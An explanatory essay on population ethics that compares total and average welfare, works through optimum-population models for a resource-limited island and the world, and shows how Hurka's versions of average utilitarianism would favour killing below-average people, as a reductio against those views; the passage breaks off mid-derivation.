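# Maximising Average Welfare with Limited Resources: Killing, Birth Limits and Population Size

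## Total and average welfare, and the question of how many people there should be

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people ever live and who they are. Examples include having a child, funding contraception, and passing a tax law that makes large families cheaper. In most of ethics, philosophers can take the population as settled and ask only how to treat the people in it.

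Suppose a planner governs an island with a fixed supply of farmland, water and fuel, and aims only for the highest possible average welfare. Once the island has enough people to work the land, each additional person leaves less for everyone else, so past some number the planner will want fewer people. With no other goal, the planner has to consider every means of raising the average, including the deaths of islanders who are doing badly. Hardly anyone accepts that last step, but it is harder to say where the reasoning fails. The mistake could be to care about the average at all, to calculate it in the particular way the planner does, or to assume that a higher average is enough to justify an act.

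### Two measures

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it, expressed as a number so that we can compare lives. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of (the usual candidates are pleasure, satisfied desires, friendship and achievement), but most arguments about population don't depend on which answer is right. Zero is the neutral level, at which a life is neither worth living nor worth avoiding.

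The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Population axiology*, starts from the two simplest ways of ranking populations. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if the sum of everyone's welfare is higher. On the average view, one outcome is better than another if welfare per person is higher. For n people with welfare levels w₁ to wₙ, the value V of an outcome is

Total view: V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

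Average view: V = (1/n) × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

As long as n stays the same, the second formula is the first divided by a constant, and dividing every score by the same positive number cannot change their order. Suppose 100 islanders can run their farms in two ways, one of which gives everybody a welfare of 10 and the other 9. The totals are 1,000 and 900 and the averages are 10 and 9, so the first policy is better on both views. Similarly, a health minister dividing medicines among existing patients doesn't need to choose between the two views, provided the medicines do not change how many people there are.

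The views separate once the number varies.

| Population | People | Welfare of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| B | 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 5 |
| C | 200 | 6 | 1,200 | 6 |

A and B are equally good on the total view, but A is clearly better on the average view. C is better than A on the total view but worse on the average view. Someone who holds the total view will accept a doubling of the population whenever welfare per person falls by less than half, while someone who holds the average view will not accept any fall, no matter how many people are added.

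Both views need a welfare scale on which one can compare the sizes of gains and losses across people, but the total view also needs a meaningful zero, as Greaves points out. If we add 3 to every number in the table, which only changes where the scale starts, A totals 1,300 and B totals 1,600, so they are no longer tied. The averages become 13 and 8, in the same order as before. An averager can therefore rank populations without settling which lives are worth living, which is convenient because that is very hard to measure. However, this also means that the line between a life worth living and a life worth avoiding plays no part in the average ranking, and several objections to the average view start from this point.

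### Sidgwick's choice

Utilitarians, who hold that the right thing to do is whatever produces the most happiness, took a long time to notice that they had two theories. Henry Sidgwick wrote in *Methods of Ethics* (1874) that many of them had "substantially overlooked" the point. He assumed that human life on average contains more pleasure than pain. He admitted that thoughtful people had denied this, but cited as evidence that the great majority of people act as if death were among the worst of evils. Given that assumption, utilitarians should want as many extra people as can join the population without lowering average happiness.

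The hard case is the one in which extra people do lower the average. Sidgwick's answer was to weigh the happiness of the newcomers against the loss to everyone else, and to encourage growth up to the point where the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is greatest. That is the total view. He set it against the point of highest average happiness, which he thought economists of the school of Thomas Malthus often took for granted. (Malthus had argued that population growth, left alone, would push most people down to bare subsistence.)

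Sidgwick argues that utilitarianism aims at happiness on the whole, and that any one person's happiness matters as an element of that whole. If so, it follows almost immediately that we should maximise total happiness. But the argument offers little to persuade someone who cares about happiness for the sake of the people who have it, and who thinks no one loses anything when a person never exists. Sidgwick recognised that his rule would seem absurdly exact to most people, but replied that we make rough calculations better when we know what precise calculation they stand in for.

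Most philosophers have agreed with him at least in part. The philosopher Kalle Grill writes in *The Sum of Averages* (2023) that few accept the total view outright, but most rival theories keep its core feature of adding up welfare, and almost nobody accepts the average view. There are exceptions. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), John Rawls attributed the average view to John Stuart Mill and the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, and named the economist John Harsanyi as an unambiguous modern proponent. The ecologist Garrett Hardin also endorsed it in his 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons.

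The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2026) in *Utilitarianism*, thinks the whole utilitarian tradition went wrong with Sidgwick. He says the early utilitarians, including Jeremy Bentham and Mill, favoured smaller families and counted the welfare of living people and of the children who would actually be born, but not that of hypothetical extra people whose existence might increase total welfare. He adds that economists today nearly always use averages when they compare the welfare of different populations.

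The political philosopher Chris Bertram, replying beneath the essay, objected that nobody can draw the line John Q needs. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so which children "would actually be born" depends on the policy being judged. The objection seems right, and it matters for the island because a planner choosing between A and C over several generations is choosing between two largely different sets of people. The planner therefore cannot first list the people who count and then work out what is best for them.

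### The case for averaging

Grill's own case for the average begins with the claim that it is more informative than the total. An enormous total could mean that people are flourishing, or only that there are a great many of them, each with a life barely worth living. A very high average means that many people must be living very good lives, though some may still be living very bad ones. Neither the total nor the average view gives any weight to equality as such. Many people also feel that the size of the future population does not matter much in itself, so long as there are enough people for rich and varied lives and humanity continues. An averager can accept this, and does not have to call a world better just because it has more people in it.

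Grill, one of the few philosophers who defend averaging in print, would apply it only to future lives with positive welfare. Suppose somebody sets up a trust fund for a person who will be born in 2207, and we then learn that the population that year will be double what we expected. Grill finds it plausible that the benefit is now worth half as much. He finds the same conclusion implausible for people already alive, since their welfare seems to matter in its own right, however many others there are. Limiting averaging to these future lives rules out most of what the island planner wanted to use it for.

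Rawls described a different argument for average welfare. Someone must choose which of several societies to join, knowing nothing about the talents, tastes or position they will have there. If they assume an equal chance of being any member, their expected welfare is w₁/n + w₂/n + … + wₙ/n, which is the average. They would therefore choose A, where their expected welfare is 10, over C, where it is 6. Rawls thought average utility was a more plausible principle than total utility, but he did not accept it as a principle of justice. He noted that the argument works only for people with no aversion to risk, and he thought that people in this position would do better to choose his own principles.

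This argument assumes that the chooser is certain to exist. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 possible people, the chooser could be any one of them, and never existing counts as zero. The chance of existing is one in ten in A and one in five in C. Expected welfare is then 1.0 in A and 1.2 in C, so the chooser takes C, which is also the better choice on the total view. Whether never existing can count as zero for anybody is disputed. But the argument supports the average view only because it guarantees the chooser a life, and a defender of the total view has no reason to grant that.

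Ordinary judgement does not settle the matter for either side. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 825 Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary civilisations, for instance 4,000 people at a happiness of +60 and 6,000 people at +40, both of which total 240,000. Participants had to accept that neither civilisation would suffer from overcrowding or run short of resources. The mean answer was 2.28 on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller, happier civilisation) to 7, with 4 as indifference. The pattern was the same among the roughly one third of participants who worked out all the totals correctly, so mistakes in arithmetic do not seem to explain it.

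When Caviola and colleagues held happiness per person constant and varied only the number of people, participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, though someone who cared only about average welfare would have been indifferent. That preference faded as the populations grew, and it reversed slightly when the choice was between one billion and ten billion. In another experiment, participants compared 1,000 people at +100 with 100,000 people at lower levels, and some were told to go with their gut while others were told to think hard. When the larger population was at +70, the gut group leaned towards the smaller one (3.51 on the same kind of scale) and the reflective group leaned very slightly towards the larger one (4.21). People seem to care about both total and average welfare, and thinking longer moves them somewhat towards the total. That is a problem for anyone who bases the average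 view on intuition alone, though the shift is modest and few people have had any practice in thinking about the subject.

### Ranking outcomes and acting on the ranking

Both views, as defined above, are rankings of outcomes, not yet rules about what anyone should do. The difference matters here because critics have often put the case against averaging in terms of killing. In 1982, for example, the philosopher Thomas Hurka charged that the average view obliges us to kill people whose happiness from now on will be below average.

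Grill thinks this is the wrong way to put it. Killing usually does great harm to other people, so the example brings in harms that have nothing to do with averaging. The average view is also primarily about which outcomes are better. To conclude from it that someone should be killed, one needs two further premises. The factual premise is that the resulting fear, grief and disorder lower the survivors' average welfare by no more than the death raises it. The moral premise is that people ought always to do whatever leads to the best outcome.

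Many people reject the moral premise. Greaves notes that moral theories may include side constraints, Robert Nozick's term for rules, such as the ban on killing, that one may not break even to bring about a better outcome. She adds that anyone who accepts such rules still needs some ranking of outcomes, since no plausible morality ignores overall good entirely. One can therefore consistently hold both the average view and an absolute ban on killing. Most people already reason this way in other settings. Caviola and colleagues cite a thought experiment in which pushing one man off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley and save several lives. Many people who agree that fewer deaths would be better still refuse to push him.

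This reply removes only part of the difficulty. Suppose an islander with below-average prospects dies of natural causes in her sleep, and nobody mourns her. Her remaining years would have been good, and nobody has killed her or broken a rule. If a version of the average view implies that the island is now better off, the ranking itself looks wrong. The reply also doesn't help the planner from the opening example, who has one goal and no side constraints, and so acts on the ranking alone.

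### Three routes to a smaller population

Suppose the island holds 200 people at welfare level 6, and the planner would prefer 100 people at level 10. The planner could order a cull, the deliberate ending of existing lives to change the size or make-up of the population. The planner could instead impose a birth limit, a rule that caps how many children people may have and ends no existing life. The population could also shrink without any rule if people chose to have fewer children.

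A cull, a birth limit and a voluntary fall in fertility could each end with 100 people at welfare level 10, but they affect people differently along the way. A cull deprives 100 people of the rest of their lives. Under a birth limit nobody dies early, but the change takes decades and the state overrides what may be the most personal decision its citizens make. If fertility falls by choice, nobody is killed or coerced. A cull also does not really turn population C into population A, because the people it kills have still lived. They count in an average over everyone who ever lives, but not in an average over the people alive at one moment.

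Voluntary birth limitation has a long history among utilitarians. John Q singles out Francis Place, who in the 1820s took serious legal risks to spread information about contraception. Place accepted Malthus's warning about population growth, but he rejected coercion and trusted families to decide sensibly once they had access to contraception. John Q's one reservation is that Place overlooked possible disagreement between husband and wife.

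Two centuries later, much of the world has taken this route without anyone planning it. More than two-thirds of people live in countries where fertility is below replacement, the level at which each generation of women just replaces itself (about 2.1 children per woman where mortality is low), according to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick write that humanity is probably below replacement as of 2026, for the first time, and that the recent fall in fertility has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries. Their model projects that world population will peak at about 9 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news article on the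 paper. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the peak would be later and higher, at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

The two forecasts differ by roughly thirty years and more than a billion people, but both end in decline. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) looked at how many children women had over their lifetimes and found that where birth rates had fallen low, they had not recovered. Government efforts to raise births can change the annual figures a lot while barely changing these lifetime totals. A planner who wants a smaller population may therefore get one without killing anybody or forbidding any birth. But the planner would not control where the decline stops, because couples decide how many children to have for their own reasons, which are unlikely to include the island's average welfare.

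## The population size that limited resources make best

A planner who is willing to let the population fall still has to know at what size the decline should stop. Economists call this size the optimum population, meaning the size that is best by a stated measure, given the resources available.

In the simplest case, nobody has to produce the goods, which Greaves compares to manna from heaven in *Optimum population size*. Suppose 1,000 units of food, fuel and everything else arrive on the island each year, however many people live there, and the islanders share them equally. With N people, each consumes 1,000/N units. An extra islander adds no goods and reduces everyone else's share, so average welfare is highest with only one islander, who consumes all 1,000 units.

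On the total view, we also need to know how welfare depends on consumption. Suppose a person's welfare is the natural logarithm of their consumption, so that one unit is the neutral level. Each doubling of consumption then adds the same amount of welfare (about 0.69), so an extra unit adds more welfare for a poor person than for a rich one. If N people share 1,000 units equally, total welfare is N × ln(1,000/N), which is greatest at about 368 people, each consuming about 2.7 units. Beyond that, the others lose more welfare by sharing with a newcomer than the newcomer gains by living.

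A bigger stock would support more people at this best level of consumption without raising it. With 10,000 units a year, the best population is about 3,680, and each person still gets 2.7 units. For another family of welfare curves that economists often use, Greaves finds that the best consumption is only about 1.5 to 2.25 times the neutral level. This will be hard to accept for anyone who feels that people in the best outcome should be many times better off than that.

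### An island where people also work

People produce most of what they consume, so a newcomer brings labour as well as needs. We can add this to the island with a single formula for consumption per head:

c(N) = 1,000N / (N² + 10,000)

When N is small, c is roughly N/10, and each new arrival makes everyone richer because the islanders can specialise and share tools. When N is large, c is roughly 1,000/N, as in the manna case. Total output can approach 1,000 units but never reach it, because the land and water cannot yield more.

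| People | Total output | Consumption of each | Output added by one more person | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 4.00 | 6.40 | 1.39 | 69 |
| 100 | 500 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.61 | 161 |
| 200 | 800 | 4.00 | 1.60 | 1.39 | 277 |
| 390 | 938 | 2.41 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 342 |
| 500 | 962 | 1.92 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 327 |
| 990 | 990 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0 |

With 50 islanders, the average is 4 units and one more person adds 6.4 to the total, so the average rises. At 100 people, a newcomer adds exactly the average, 5 units. Later newcomers add less than the average and lower it, so the averager stops at 100.

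The totaller keeps going. With 200 islanders, a newcomer consumes 4 units and adds 1.6, so the others must give up 2.4 units between them. At that level of consumption a unit is worth a quarter of a point of welfare, because the slope of ln c is 1/c, so the others lose 0.6 in all. The newcomer has a life worth 1.39, and total welfare goes up by about 0.79. At about 390 people the newcomer consumes 2.41 units and adds only 0.30. The others give up 2.11 units, which costs them 0.88 of welfare, exactly what the newcomer's life is worth. If F′(N) is the output that one more person adds and w′(c) is the welfare that one more unit of consumption adds, the condition is

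w(c) = w′(c) × (c − F′(N))

The total-view optimum is larger than the average-view optimum whenever life at the peak of the average is worth living, because an extra person near the peak makes almost no difference to anyone else and adds one more good life. The size of the gap depends on where we put the neutral level, which affects only the total-view optimum. If a life became worth living only at 2 units of consumption instead of 1, the total-view optimum would drop from 390 to about 216. At 5 units it would drop to 100, the same as the average-view optimum.

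Critics of the total view often have in mind the repugnant conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of very good lives. On this island, lives would be barely worth living at just under 990 people, since welfare reaches zero at 990, but the total view favours stopping at 390. Greaves distinguishes the repugnant conclusion, which covers all imaginable populations and which the total view does imply, from the claim that some such population is the best one real resources allow. The second claim would hold only if welfare changed with population size in a very odd way.

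The two planners also disagree only about populations between 100 and 390. Both would welcome growth at 60 islanders and prefer fewer people at 500. This may partly explain the finding in *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation* (Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears, 2022) that average and total measures often recommend the same policy in applied research, even when the policy is about population size itself.

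### From Malthus to Dasgupta

In 1798, Malthus described where unchecked growth would end rather than which population size would be best. If the islanders kept having children until consumption fell to 1 unit, there would be about 990 of them.

John Stuart Mill came much closer to the later theory in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He argued that a stationary state, in which population and capital stop growing, need not be bad, since people could keep improving how they lived. He also thought that the most populous countries were already dense enough to get the main benefits of cooperation. The peak in the table is based on the same idea, though Mill did not calculate one.

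In the early twentieth century the economists Edwin Cannan and Knut Wicksell studied the peak itself. Wicksell described two opposing forces, the gains from working together and the losses from dividing the land among more people, and put the optimum where they balance. Greaves points out that nearly all the early economists writing about optimum population assumed the goal was the average welfare of the people alive at the time. Sidgwick had argued for maximising total welfare decades before, but James Meade worked out what that meant for an economy with production, in *Trade and Welfare* (1955). The condition that gave 390 on the island is Meade's, and Partha Dasgupta named it the Meade rule in 1969.

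These optima can all change, because they depend on what people know and what equipment they have. Suppose an invention doubles the island's output at every population size. The average still peaks at 100 people, who now get 10 units each. The total-view optimum rises from 390 to about 750, because the population can now nearly double before a newcomer lowers the others' welfare by more than the newcomer's own welfare adds. Someone maximising the average would therefore use the whole improvement to make lives better, while someone maximising the total would use most of it to support more people.

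Dasgupta's 1969 paper also took time into account. In Greaves's illustration, a farming community can eat all its rice this year or keep some as seed, so today's population affects how many people the land can feed later. Dasgupta looked for the path of population, consumption and saving with the greatest total welfare over time, giving later welfare somewhat less weight. If doubling both people and capital always doubled output, the best population would change at a constant rate for ever. If that rate were positive, the population would grow without limit, which is impossible on a finite planet. If doubling both less than doubled output, the best population would settle at a constant size, and consumption would settle at the same multiple of the neutral level as in the manna case.

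These models show what the optimal population size depends on, but they are a poor guide to what that size is. Greaves works through one with simple curves for output and welfare, in which a single ratio summarises how productive people are and how much consumption improves their welfare. The optimum is about 5,000 people when the ratio is 11, 8 million when it is 70, 10 billion when it is 420, and 500 trillion when it is 6,300. Because the optimum rises with the fourth power of the ratio, anyone who overestimates the ratio by 10% will overestimate the optimum by 46%.

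### Resources that run out

So far, the islanders have lived on a yearly flow of resources. The US National Academies distinguish farmland, which can stay productive for ever if people look after it, from fuels and minerals, which are in finite supply in the earth's crust. If the islanders instead live off a seam of coal, the number of people alive today affects how many can ever live there.

Economists had usually found that the more weight a planner puts on the number of people, the larger the population the planner will choose. Lawson and Spears, in *Optimal population and exhaustible resource constraints*, show that this can reverse for today's population when a resource runs out. If the planner discounts the future only slightly, a planner closer to the total view may want fewer people today than a planner closer to the average view. (In an earlier treatment of exhaustible resources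 and population, Lane (1977), in *Exhaustible Resources*, left the accumulation of capital out.)

Suppose, for example, that the island has 1,000 tonnes of coal. People alive now each burn 5 tonnes over their lives and have a welfare of 3. Later generations will have better stoves and burn only 1 tonne each, but their welfare will be 2. Each extra person now uses coal that would have supported five people later, so the total gains 3 and loses 10. The totaller therefore wants only as many people today as it takes to keep the island populated. The averager prefers more people now if the average covers everyone who ever lives, because people now have better lives. If the totaller counts future welfare at only a fifth of its value, the loss shrinks from 10 to 2, and the totaller also wants more people now. Lawson and Spears applied their own, much fuller model to climate change and found that,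 with plausible numbers, the effect can change both the size and the direction of the best population policy.

People who want a smaller population have often given climate change as their main reason. In 2010 the British environmentalist Jonathon Porritt called the case basic mathematics, since we know roughly how much greenhouse gas we can emit over the next few decades and have to divide it among however many people there are. Greaves (2017), in *Climate change and optimum population*, argues that this uses the wrong quantity. Peak warming depends almost entirely on the total amount of carbon dioxide people emit, and hardly at all on how fast they emit it. Eight billion people who each emit 5 tonnes a year will emit 2,000 billion tonnes in 50 years. Four billion people emitting the same amount each per year will take 100 years to reach that total.

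Greaves calls this population spreading, because the same number of lives is spread over a longer time. If the world gave up fossil fuels only after a fixed number of people had lived and produced emissions, a smaller population would delay the warming but not reduce it.

Greaves doesn't think this is quite what would happen. Sun, wind and tides supply energy at a rate that doesn't depend on population size, so with fewer people alive at once, each could get more of their energy from those sources and burn less fuel. The effect on research is harder to predict. A smaller population has fewer researchers at any one time, but they can learn more from earlier results before the next billion people are born. Greaves guesses that total emissions would fall, but says she has neither hard data nor rigorous theory to support this.

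Slower warming could also do less damage, even if the peak were just as high. Tree species can shift their range by about 1 kilometre a decade and rodents by about 12, while the climate they depend on may move 10 to 20 kilometres a decade, and possibly up to 70. Farmers face a similar limit, because one trial of a new crop takes one growing season regardless of population size. So fewer people would probably help, but for reasons largely unrelated to Porritt's arithmetic.

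Samways (2026), in *Population growth, climate policy and sustainable futures*, starts from the claim that population growth is a primary driver of emissions. That is fair for yearly emissions, since world population rose by 87% and income per head by 103% between 1970 and 2010, and both pushed emissions up. But Budolfson, Geruso and Kuruc (2023), in *Is Less Really More?*, estimated how much cooler a smaller population would leave the planet and found the difference to be small, because of timing. They judge it insignificant beside other effects of population, including the effect on innovation, since everyone can use a new idea at once. Climate change therefore seems a weak basis for choosing a population size. The choice between average and total welfare may matter more for how quickly to cut emissions. Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues, in *Impact of population growth and population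 ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, find that the right pace depends importantly on which of the two is the goal.

### Estimates for the whole world

Some researchers have nevertheless estimated the best world population. In *Optimum Human Population Size*, Daily, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (1994) used energy use as a rough measure of all the damage people do to the environment. The world was then using about 13 terawatts, and they found it hard to imagine a sustainable civilisation that used more than 9. They lowered this to 6 to leave room for error, and assumed that each person would use 3 kilowatts, compared with 7.5 in rich countries at the time. This gives a population of 2 billion, or 1.5 billion if a wider margin for error lowers the limit to 4.5 terawatts. Meadows (1994) reported that David Pimentel, a professor at Cornell, had also estimated about 2 billion.

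The division is correct, but the result depends on the figures used. With no safety margin it would be 3 billion, and if everybody used as much energy as people in rich countries then did, 6 terawatts would support only 800 million. The limit of 9 terawatts is a judgement about the technology of the early 1990s, and a world that ran on cleaner energy could use more. Daily and colleagues accepted that new technology might shift the optimum considerably. They also expected the population, then 5.5 billion, to at least double before it could fall, but current projections put the peak below that.

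They also had aims other than maximising average welfare. They wanted enough people for lively cities and a variety of cultures, but few enough to leave wilderness and other species alone. They argued that a small population could last for thousands or even millions of years, so more people would live in total than if a large population used up the planet. This is a total-view argument for a small population, with the same structure as the coal example.

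The most detailed recent figure comes from the Dasgupta Review, a study of the economics of biodiversity that Partha Dasgupta led for the British government. *How Many People Can Earth Support in Comfort?* (Dasgupta, 2024), an annex to the Review's Cambridge edition, which went online in 2025, starts from a world of 7.8 billion people producing $120 trillion a year. Dasgupta assumes that humanity takes 1.5 times as much from nature as nature can regenerate, which is on the cautious side of the usual estimates. Output in his model is the square root of the product of capital and the number of workers, where capital includes both nature and things people have made. He divides the capital by 1.5 to make it sustainable, and asks how many people could then have $20,000 a year each.

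His answer is 3.3 billion people, roughly the world population of the early 1960s. The inputs he gives yield a figure closer to 3.1 billion, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. He also finds that 9 billion people could sustainably have about $11,840 each, close to the world average in 2000.

This result depends heavily on the target income. In the square-root formula, the number of people who can live sustainably falls with the square of their income. Halving the target to $10,000 raises that number to more than 12 billion, well above any projected peak.

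It is also hard to call 3.3 billion an optimum on either view. The model has no gains from cooperation, so income per head rises whenever the population falls, and an averager would prefer a population of one, as in the manna case. For a totaller with the island's logarithmic welfare curve, the best income in this model is about 1.65 times the neutral level. An income of $20,000 would therefore be best only if life on less than about $12,000 a year were not worth living. The average income on Earth in 2000 was roughly $12,000, and few people would say that the average life then was barely worth living.

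Dasgupta has estimated the number of people who could live sustainably at a standard he considers comfortable. He offers it less as a prescription than as a sign of how quickly people have overstrained nature, and it serves that purpose well. But a sustainable population need not be the best one. Pindyck (2024), in *Population, Productivity, and Sustainable Consumption*, built a model in which productivity and population grow unpredictably and human lives can have value in themselves. With plausible numbers, sustainable consumption is well below the level that maximises welfare. A planner who aimed only to maximise welfare might therefore deliberately use up some natural wealth.

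Dasgupta, Dasgupta and Barrett (2021), in *Population, Ecological Footprint and the Sustainable Development Goals*, agree that this could make sense in a world with plenty of healthy ecosystems, but reply that the world is no longer like that. They report that between 1992 and 2014 the value of produced capital per head doubled, while the value of natural capital per head fell by almost 40%. They also doubt that technology will close the gap soon. With growth as usual, closing it by 2030 would have required people to become 10% more efficient each year at turning nature's services into output, compared with 3.5% a year in recent decades. They openly describe all these estimates as crude.

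Other calculations by Dasgupta give different numbers. Cafaro's *What is the optimal human population?*, a summary written for the Overpopulation Project, which campaigns for smaller populations, describes a paper in which Dasgupta and Aisha Dasgupta estimated that the world could sustain an output of about $70 trillion a year. They divided this by $20,000 per person and got 3.5 billion people. At $10,000 the same division gives 7 billion. The square-root model allows more than 12 billion because it lets extra workers add to output, which the division treats as fixed. A later version of the paper measured each person's impact by what they produce instead of what they consume, and the paper's figure dropped to 1.8 billion.

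Dasgupta has also calculated an optimum in the strict sense. He used a compromise between average and total welfare that gives less weight to people in future generations, and Cafaro reports that the best population ranged from 500 million to 5 billion. Cafaro would halve both ends of that range to leave half the Earth for other species.

All these figures are far below most estimates of the maximum number of people the planet could support. Greaves cites a 1995 survey by Joel Cohen of 65 such estimates, half of which lay between 5 and 14 billion, with a further third above 20 billion. Researchers therefore disagree widely even about the maximum, which is not the same as the best size. The cautious estimates tend to assume that technology will not improve much. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report, assumed that farmland could never yield more than four times the average of the time. In 1998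 the economist Julian Simon described a commercial high-technology farm that fed at least 125 times as many people per hectare as that limit allowed.

Population pressure may be one cause of such improvements. The economist Ester Boserup argued that European farmers adopted more productive methods because they had become too numerous for the old ones, and Greaves finds her history convincing. If the same is true today, Dasgupta's calculation leaves out part of what people contribute, because it varies their number while holding technology fixed. But nobody can be sure that the next invention will arrive in time, and a population that grows on the assumption that it will may crash. Greaves thinks that optimists and pessimists about technology differ largely in temperament, and that evidence may not settle the matter. She concludes that we do not know whether the world, left to itself, would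 end up above or below the optimum on the total view.

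## Averaging over the people alive now: why killing raises the score

If a planner scores the island by the average welfare of whoever is alive at the time, a cull raises the score faster than a fall in births does. The planner would have some reason to order one even if there were plenty of land and fuel for everyone.

### Six theories with one name

Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, counted six versions of average utilitarianism, but philosophers who accuse it of recommending murder usually treat it as a single theory. Scoring a whole history requires combining welfare across both people and times. Adding in both directions gives the same total in either order, but if any step uses averaging, the order can change the result.

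Suppose Anna lives for two years at a welfare of 10 a year. Ben has a welfare of 6 a year and either dies after one year or lives for both. The four main theories, with Hurka's labels, score the two cases as follows.

| Theory | First step | Second step | Ben dies after one year | Ben lives both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Add up the years of each life | Average across lives | 13 | 16 |
| A2 | Average across the people alive each year | Add up the years | 18 | 16 |
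| A3 | Average over the years of each life | Average across lives | 8 | 8 |
| A4 | Average across the people alive each year | Average over the years | 9 | 8 |

Ben's second year is good for him and does not make Anna worse off. It raises the score on A1, the lifetime average. A2 and A4 are the two forms of the momentary average, which starts from the people alive at one time. Ben's second year lowers the score on both, because the average that year is 8 with him and would be 10 without him.

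Ben's second year makes no difference on A3, but killing can be better on A3 for a different reason. Hurka imagines a man who has enjoyed 1,000 units of happiness every year so far and will enjoy 900 a year from now on. If he is forty and would live to eighty, the extra years lower his yearly average from 1,000 to 950, so on A3 it is better if he dies now. This result depends on how his future compares with his own past, not on how happy his neighbours are.

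The last two theories, A5 and A6, add across people and average across times. Hurka thought they were probably the least attractive of the six and left readers to work out their consequences. A5 averages welfare over the years of each life and then adds up the lives, so it also favours an early death for the man whose best years are behind him. A6 adds up the welfare of everyone alive each year and then averages those sums over the years. The man's 900 units raise each year's sum, so A6 favours keeping him alive.

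Hurka also had a more theoretical objection to A1 and A2, which average across people but add across times. Sidgwick had asked why an egoist should care equally about every time in his own life but not at all about other people, when the question of why to care has the same form in both cases. It is similarly hard to see what difference between people and times could justify averaging across people but adding across times. A3 and A4 avoid this problem by averaging across both, but Hurka thought their practical consequences were even worse.

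Greaves finds that writers on the best population size quite often rely on something like the momentary average without saying so. It is convenient because surveys and national accounts describe people as they are now. But it requires a figure for how well each person is doing at a given moment, and Grill doubts that such figures always mean much, since a friendship or an accomplishment makes a life better without belonging to any particular day.

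Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, report that macroeconomists and climate economists often use a similar measure, an average for each period, partly because it is easy to compute and partly out of tradition. These economists don't always make clear whether they are averaging people's welfare during the period or the lifetime welfare of a generation. In the climate study by Scovronick and colleagues, for example, the "average" option adds up each period's discounted average. Nobody who builds such a model is proposing to kill anyone, but if a heatwave killed only poor people and left everyone else's consumption unchanged, consumption per head would rise, and a measure based on it would record an improvement.

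### What one death does to the average

Suppose n people have an average welfare of m, and one of them, whose welfare is w, dies. The others' welfare adds up to nm − w, and there are n − 1 of them, so the new average is

(nm − w) / (n − 1) = m + (m − w) / (n − 1)

The average therefore rises by (m − w)/(n − 1), which is positive whenever the person who died was below average.

Hurka applied this to an extremely happy world. Everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year except one person, who enjoys 900. On the same scale, the happiest person today reaches 10. If the world has 1,000 people, the average is 999.9, and his death would raise it by 0.1. If he had forty years left, he would lose 36,000 units, the sum of the yearly averages would rise by 4, and no survivor would be any happier. In a world of eight billion, the average would rise by only about one eighty-millionth of a unit a year,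 but someone whose only aim is to maximise the average has no reason to turn down a small gain.

Greaves considers this a flagrant breach of the Strong Pareto principle, under which one outcome is better overall than another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Letting the man live is better for him and worse for nobody, yet it scores lower. She counts Pareto principles for a fixed population among the least controversial in moral philosophy. She therefore thinks that even someone who can tolerate the drawbacks of the lifetime average should reject the momentary average.

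The same measure can also go wrong when nobody dies early, because it gives a year of someone's life less weight when more people are alive. Greaves describes a change that makes a man called Joe more miserable in his youth and more satisfied in middle age, leaving his life as a whole exactly as good as before. Suppose Joe loses 10 units of welfare in one year of his youth, when 100 people are alive, and gains 10 in one year of middle age, when 200 are. The loss lowers the average for the first year by 0.1, but the gain raises the average for the second by only 0.05. A2 therefore counts the change as bad, although it is not bad for Joe or anyone else.

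The removal formula also does not depend on the neutral level. Suppose the average welfare on an island is −5 and one islander is at −2, so every further year is worse for her than no life at all. Since m − w is −3, her death would lower the average. Maximising the momentary average therefore means keeping her alive, only because the people around her are suffering more.

### Repeating the calculation

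Each cull raises the average, so some of the survivors may now be below it. Suppose five islanders have welfare levels of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the planner removes everyone below the average in each round.

| Stage | Welfare of those alive | Average | Below average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 6 | 4, 2 | 30 |
| After one cull | 10, 8, 6 | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| After two culls | 10, 8 | 9 | 8 | 18 |
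| After three culls | 10 | 10 | Nobody | 10 |

The islander at 8 was well above average at the start. Her life has not changed, but after two culls she is the least happy person left. Wolff, in *Mean, Mode and Median Utilitarianism*, calls this the problem of the ecstatic, because repeated culls leave only a small, ecstatically happy group. He finds that the median does no better. Greaves makes the same point with people at every level from 100 to 110, where even 100 is an extremely good life. If each person's level stays constant, the momentary average is highest when everyone below 110 dies as soon as possible.

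The two forms of the momentary average give different results in the last round. A lone survivor cannot have children, so the island's history ends when she dies. A2 adds up the years, so losing the later ones greatly lowers the score. If the five islanders and their descendants would have lived for 1,000 years at an average of 6, those years would have contributed 6,000, while the survivor's forty years at 10 contribute only 400. A planner using A2 would therefore stop killing while there were still enough people to produce the next generation. A4 averages the years, so ending the history early does not in itself lower the score. If earlier years also averaged 6, forty years at 10 followed by extinction would score higher than another 1,000 years at 6.

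### Equally happy people on a crowded island

Nobody's life got better in any of these rounds. The average rose only because the planner stopped counting people who were below it, which is the composition effect. When resources are short, a death can also have a resource effect, because the survivors have more to share and their own welfare rises. We can separate the two with a simple sum:

Rise in the average = (survivors' average before the deaths − everyone's average before) + (survivors' average after − survivors' average before)

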